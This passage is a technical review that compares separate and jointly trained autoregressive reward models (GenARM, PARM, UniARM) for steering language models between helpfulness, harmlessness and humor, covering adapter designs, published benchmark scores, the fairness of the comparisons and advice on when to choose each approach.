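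Xu and colleagues then used the same 7-billion-parameter ARMs to steer a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model, and its scores again traced a front between the two attributes. They had no baselines at this size because they lacked the computing resources to train a model that large. The result therefore shows that the weights still work on a larger model, but not how the trade-off compares with training the larger model directly.

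This comparison remains the best evidence for separate ARMs. It used GenARM's own settings, including the hand-set rule for the exponents, and its judge was independent of the training labels. It did not include a jointly trained ARM because PARM came later.

### PARM: one ARM for every preference vector

Lin and colleagues propose a single model, the preference-aware ARM (PARM), that takes the preference vector as an input. PARM is meant to address conflicts between separate ARMs and the k extra forward passes per token that k attributes require.

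The preference vector changes the model through its adapter. PARM inserts a small square matrix, W, between the two thin matrices of an ordinary LoRA adapter, B and A:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\, B\, W(\alpha)\, A$$

Here θ₀ is the original weight matrix and s is a fixed scale factor. In the experiments, W consists of two 4 × 4 blocks. The first is the same for every preference vector and can represent what the attributes have in common, while the second is a linear function of α. With two attributes, only 32 learned numbers per weight matrix determine how α changes the model. B and A together contain 65,536 learned numbers for a matrix of the size used in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

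Each training step draws a random preference vector and builds the adapter for it. It then computes the usual ARM loss on a batch of pairs for each attribute, multiplies each loss by that attribute's weight, and updates the adapter to reduce the sum. After many draws, the model should have learned a suitable ARM for any preference vector. At inference, the program builds the adapter for the user's α once and steers with it as it would with any single ARM.

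Lin and colleagues prove that, with B and A fixed, different choices of W can produce changes in r² independent directions, compared with r for ordinary LoRA of rank r. They conclude that their adapter is more expressive, but for any one preference vector, multiplying B by W gives an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank. The benefit is instead that many preference vectors can share B and A.

The benefit of joint training depends heavily on the adapter's design. Separate ARMs reached a hypervolume of 99.34 and an MIP of 0.80. When Lin and colleagues trained jointly with an older adapter, SVD-LoRA, hypervolume rose by only 2.5%, to 101.81, and MIP rose to 1.62. Joint training with PARM's adapter reached 113.38 and 2.59.

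### UniARM's change to the adapter

In PARM, both blocks of the adapter extract features from the text. Xie and colleagues argue that the shared block may pick up features specific to one attribute, and that the attributes' own features may become mixed together. In UniARM, only the shared block reads the text, and the preference vector then scales and shifts its output:

$$\tilde{h} = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta$$

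The vector h′ holds the shared features, and ⊙ means each feature has its own multiplier. The program computes γ and η from a short description of each attribute, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." It converts the descriptions into vectors, averages them using the user's weights, and passes the average through a small trained network. It can then merge the scaling into the model's weights, so UniARM runs as fast as PARM.

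Xie and colleagues added a second loss. For each randomly drawn α, they computed a weighted total of the reward models' scores for each response and treated the response with the higher total as preferred. With the new adapter alone, the hypervolume was 123.53 and the MIP was 3.23. Adding the second loss raised them to 129.16 and 3.58.

### The published scores

The table shows hypervolume followed by MIP for helpfulness and harmlessness. In every row, the ARMs started from Alpaca-7B.

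| Source | Base model | Separate ARMs | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | 99.34 / 0.80 | 113.38 / 2.59 | |
| Xie and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | 97.68 / 1.78 | 108.95 / 2.75 | 129.16 / 3.58 |
| Chen and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | 110.66 / 0.506 | 102.64 / 0.502 | |
| Lin and colleagues | Alpaca-65B | 114.76 / 1.81 | 121.73 / 3.46 | |
| Xie and colleagues | Alpaca-65B | 111.72 / 1.99 | 120.85 / 3.52 | 131.81 / 3.76 |
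| Chen and colleagues | Alpaca-65B | 262.23 / 0.722 | 221.96 / 0.657 | |

Lin et al. and Xie et al. also compared separate ARMs with joint ones on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Lin et al. measured times for 512 tokens and Xie et al. for 128, and they used different GPUs.

| Source and method | Size of ARMs and base model | HV | MIP | Time | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, separate ARMs | 1.1B and 7B | 44.38 | 0.93 | 48.39 s | 4.59 million |
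| Lin and colleagues, PARM | 1.1B and 7B | 82.12 | 1.42 | 38.96 s | 1.53 million |
| Xie and colleagues, separate ARMs | 7B and 13B | 97.37 | 1.07 | 18.61 s | 18.87 million |
| Xie and colleagues, PARM | 7B and 13B | 119.16 | 1.21 | 8.69 s | 6.29 million |
| Xie and colleagues, UniARM | 7B and 13B | 125.62 | 1.34 | 8.69 s | 6.29 million |

Lin and colleagues describe PARM as k times faster, but in their own test with three attributes, it was only 1.24 times faster. The base model, which was much larger than the ARMs in that test, still has to run for every token. In Xie and colleagues' test, where each ARM was more than half the size of the base model, PARM was 2.1 times faster.

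The difference in trained parameters hardly matters if the separate ARMs share one starting model, because even 18.87 million is only about 0.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Is the comparison fair?

Lin and colleagues trained the separate ARMs for one pass through the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and PARM for two passes. Xie and colleagues did the same in their rerun, and on the three-attribute task they gave PARM and UniARM three passes and the separate ARMs one. The extra training may account for some of the advantage of PARM and UniARM. It cannot explain the largest advantage, because in Lin and colleagues' three-attribute test every model had one pass and PARM's hypervolume was still 85% higher.

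The separate ARMs also ran with uncalibrated weights and the same β_r for every attribute, unlike in Xu and colleagues' test. A mismatch in scale hurts separate ARMs in particular, because a joint model learns during training how to respond to each preference vector. Calibration might therefore close part of the gap without retraining.

The baseline's MIP was 0.80 in Lin and colleagues' test but 1.78 in Xie and colleagues' rerun, with the same reported training settings. PARM's lead over the baseline shrank from 1.79 to 0.97. The other three methods that both groups tested rose by only 0.16 to 0.21, perhaps because Xie and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens instead of 1,024. With the 65-billion-parameter base model, the baseline rose by just 0.18, so the 0.80 looks like an outlier. Neither group reports repeated training runs, which would show how much such scores vary by chance.

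In the three-attribute experiments, the same reward models labeled the training pairs and graded the responses. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Lin and colleagues used a dataset with its own labels, but they do not say clearly whether they trained on those labels. Xie and colleagues describe labeling training pairs with reward models as their general method.

A shared grader helps every ARM trained on its labels, but it probably helps UniARM most. The extra loss trains UniARM to give a higher reward to the response with the higher weighted score, and MIP is the average of that weighted score. Even without this loss, UniARM kept most of its advantage over PARM.

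Chen and colleagues trained the separate ARMs on the dataset's own labels for the more helpful and the safer response. In their rerun, the separate ARMs' hypervolume was 8% higher than PARM's with the small base model and 18% higher with the large one, although the ARMs' adapters had half the rank that Lin and colleagues used. On MIP, the two methods practically tied with the small model, and the separate ARMs did better with the large one.

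Oddly, switching to the larger base model in this rerun more than doubled the separate ARMs' hypervolume, compared with a 16% increase in Lin and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues also used only eight preference vectors and always picked the most likely token. Their result is a good reason to doubt that joint training is always better, but it is too weak to show that separate training is.

A developer could learn more from the two ends of the sweep, where one attribute has all the weight. There, PARM's loss reduces to the loss for that attribute, and the sampler uses only one of the separate ARMs, so conflict between ARMs cannot cause a difference. If PARM still does better, the likely causes are longer training, a better adapter, or something useful it learned from the other attribute's data.

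### The two methods aim at different targets

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a joint ARM and a set of separate ARMs would not generally agree. Take one pair of responses, and let p_i be the share of labelers who prefer the first response on attribute i. Let m be the joint ARM's margin, meaning β_r times the difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses. The joint loss for this pair is

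$$\sum_i \alpha_i \big[-p_i \log \sigma(m) - (1-p_i)\log \sigma(-m)\big] = -\bar{p}\,\log \sigma(m) - (1-\bar{p})\log \sigma(-m)$$

where p̄ = Σ α_i p_i is the weighted average of the preference probabilities. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = p̄. Separate ARMs instead learn one margin per attribute, and the calibrated sampler adds these up with the user's weights:

$$m_{\text{joint}} = \log\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}, \qquad m_{\text{separate}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

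Joint training thus averages probabilities, while separate training averages log-odds. Suppose 99% of labelers find the first response safer, but only 20% find it more helpful. At equal weights, the average probability is 0.595, which gives a joint margin of 0.38. The two log-odds are 4.60 and −1.39, which average to a separate margin of 1.60. Both margins are positive, so both methods favor the safer first response, but the separate ARMs favor it much more strongly.

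| Harmlessness weight | Joint margin | Separate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.60 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

At a harmlessness weight of 0.3, the separate and joint ARMs rank the responses differently. The joint ARM effectively limits each attribute's influence in proportion to its weight, so even near-unanimous agreement that a response is dangerous cannot count for more than harmlessness's share. If agreement rose from 99% to 99.99%, the joint margin at equal weights would barely change, while the separate margin would rise from 1.60 to 3.91.

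Separate ARMs match the stated objective of maximizing the weighted sum of the rewards. This suits harmlessness if strong agreement among labelers is a sign of serious harm. But if labelers agree just as strongly about trivial differences, a minor attribute could outweigh a more important one. Voting is more robust to that problem.

The derivation treats each pair separately, but a real joint ARM has to fit all pairs with one reward. Averages of Bradley-Terry probabilities do not generally follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the ARM can only approximate these margins. In addition, when a reward model supplies the labels, every p_i is 0 or 1. The joint target at equal weights is then a tie whenever two attributes conflict, whether the violation is slight or severe. UniARM's extra loss partly corrects this by labeling pairs according to the weighted scores, which reflect the size of the differences.

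The different targets are unlikely to explain PARM's better scores, because MIP measures the weighted sum of scores, which is closer to the separate ARMs' target than to PARM's. Differences in training and mismatched scales are more plausible explanations.

### What a zero weight on harmlessness does

Setting the harmlessness weight to zero can make responses less cautious than the base model's own. The helpfulness ARM was trained largely on harmful requests, with labels that marked the more helpful answer regardless of harm, so it can push the base model towards compliance. A joint ARM with the harmlessness weight at zero has the same training objective as the helpfulness ARM.

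Lin and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. The PARM-steered model lists ways to do it, including giving false information and using a fake identity, when all the weight is on helpfulness. When all the weight is on harmlessness, it refuses and suggests legal ways to save money on insurance.

The usual metrics reward this behavior. When harmlessness has zero weight, it contributes nothing to MIP, so more thorough harmful instructions raise the score. They can also raise hypervolume by extending the front towards higher helpfulness. In the classroom example, UniARM's answer at this weight was more helpful than PARM's but also more harmful, with repeated advice on not getting caught.

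A developer should therefore set a minimum harmlessness weight before letting users adjust the balance, and choose it by testing harmful prompts. Equal weights may not be enough, since PARM's answer at that setting still explained how to vandalize the classroom and scored −36.25 on harmlessness. The developer should check the worst responses as well as the average, and still needs a separate filter for anything the system must never write.

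### When to choose separate or joint training

Separate ARMs are the better choice when the attributes are likely to change. To add humor or replace an outdated harmlessness policy, the developer trains and calibrates one new ARM and leaves the others unchanged. PARM would need retraining on the data for all the attributes. UniARM's extra loss also requires scores for every attribute on the same pair of responses, which may be hard to get if different teams own the data. With separate ARMs, the developer can also see which one gave a particular token a low score.

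Joint training is more attractive when the attributes are fixed and responses have to be fast. Judging by parameter counts, with a base model of N billion parameters and k attributes, separate ARMs of n billion parameters each need roughly (N + kn)/(N + n) times as much compute per token as a single joint ARM of the same size. For a 70-billion-parameter base model and 7-billion-parameter ARMs, that is 9% more compute with two attributes, 36% more with five and 82% more with ten. Running the ARMs in parallel on several GPUs would shorten the wait without reducing the compute.

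Many attributes also make joint training harder. With uniformly drawn preference vectors, one attribute gets more than 90% of the weight in 20% of draws when there are two attributes, but in only 0.05% when there are five, so a run of 500 updates would probably include no such vector. Chen and colleagues trained PARM with a distribution that favors extreme vectors, which would raise the figure for five attributes to about 2%. With ten attributes, a developer who chooses joint training for its speed should test the extreme vectors separately, because a good average over the sweep could hide poor results there.

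For two or three attributes and a large base model, separate ARMs are a sensible starting point, since the extra compute is small and each model is easier to test and replace. If speed later becomes a problem, the developer can train a joint ARM on the same preference pairs and compare it with the calibrated separate ones. Both should get the same number of passes through the data, and the judge should not have helped label the data.
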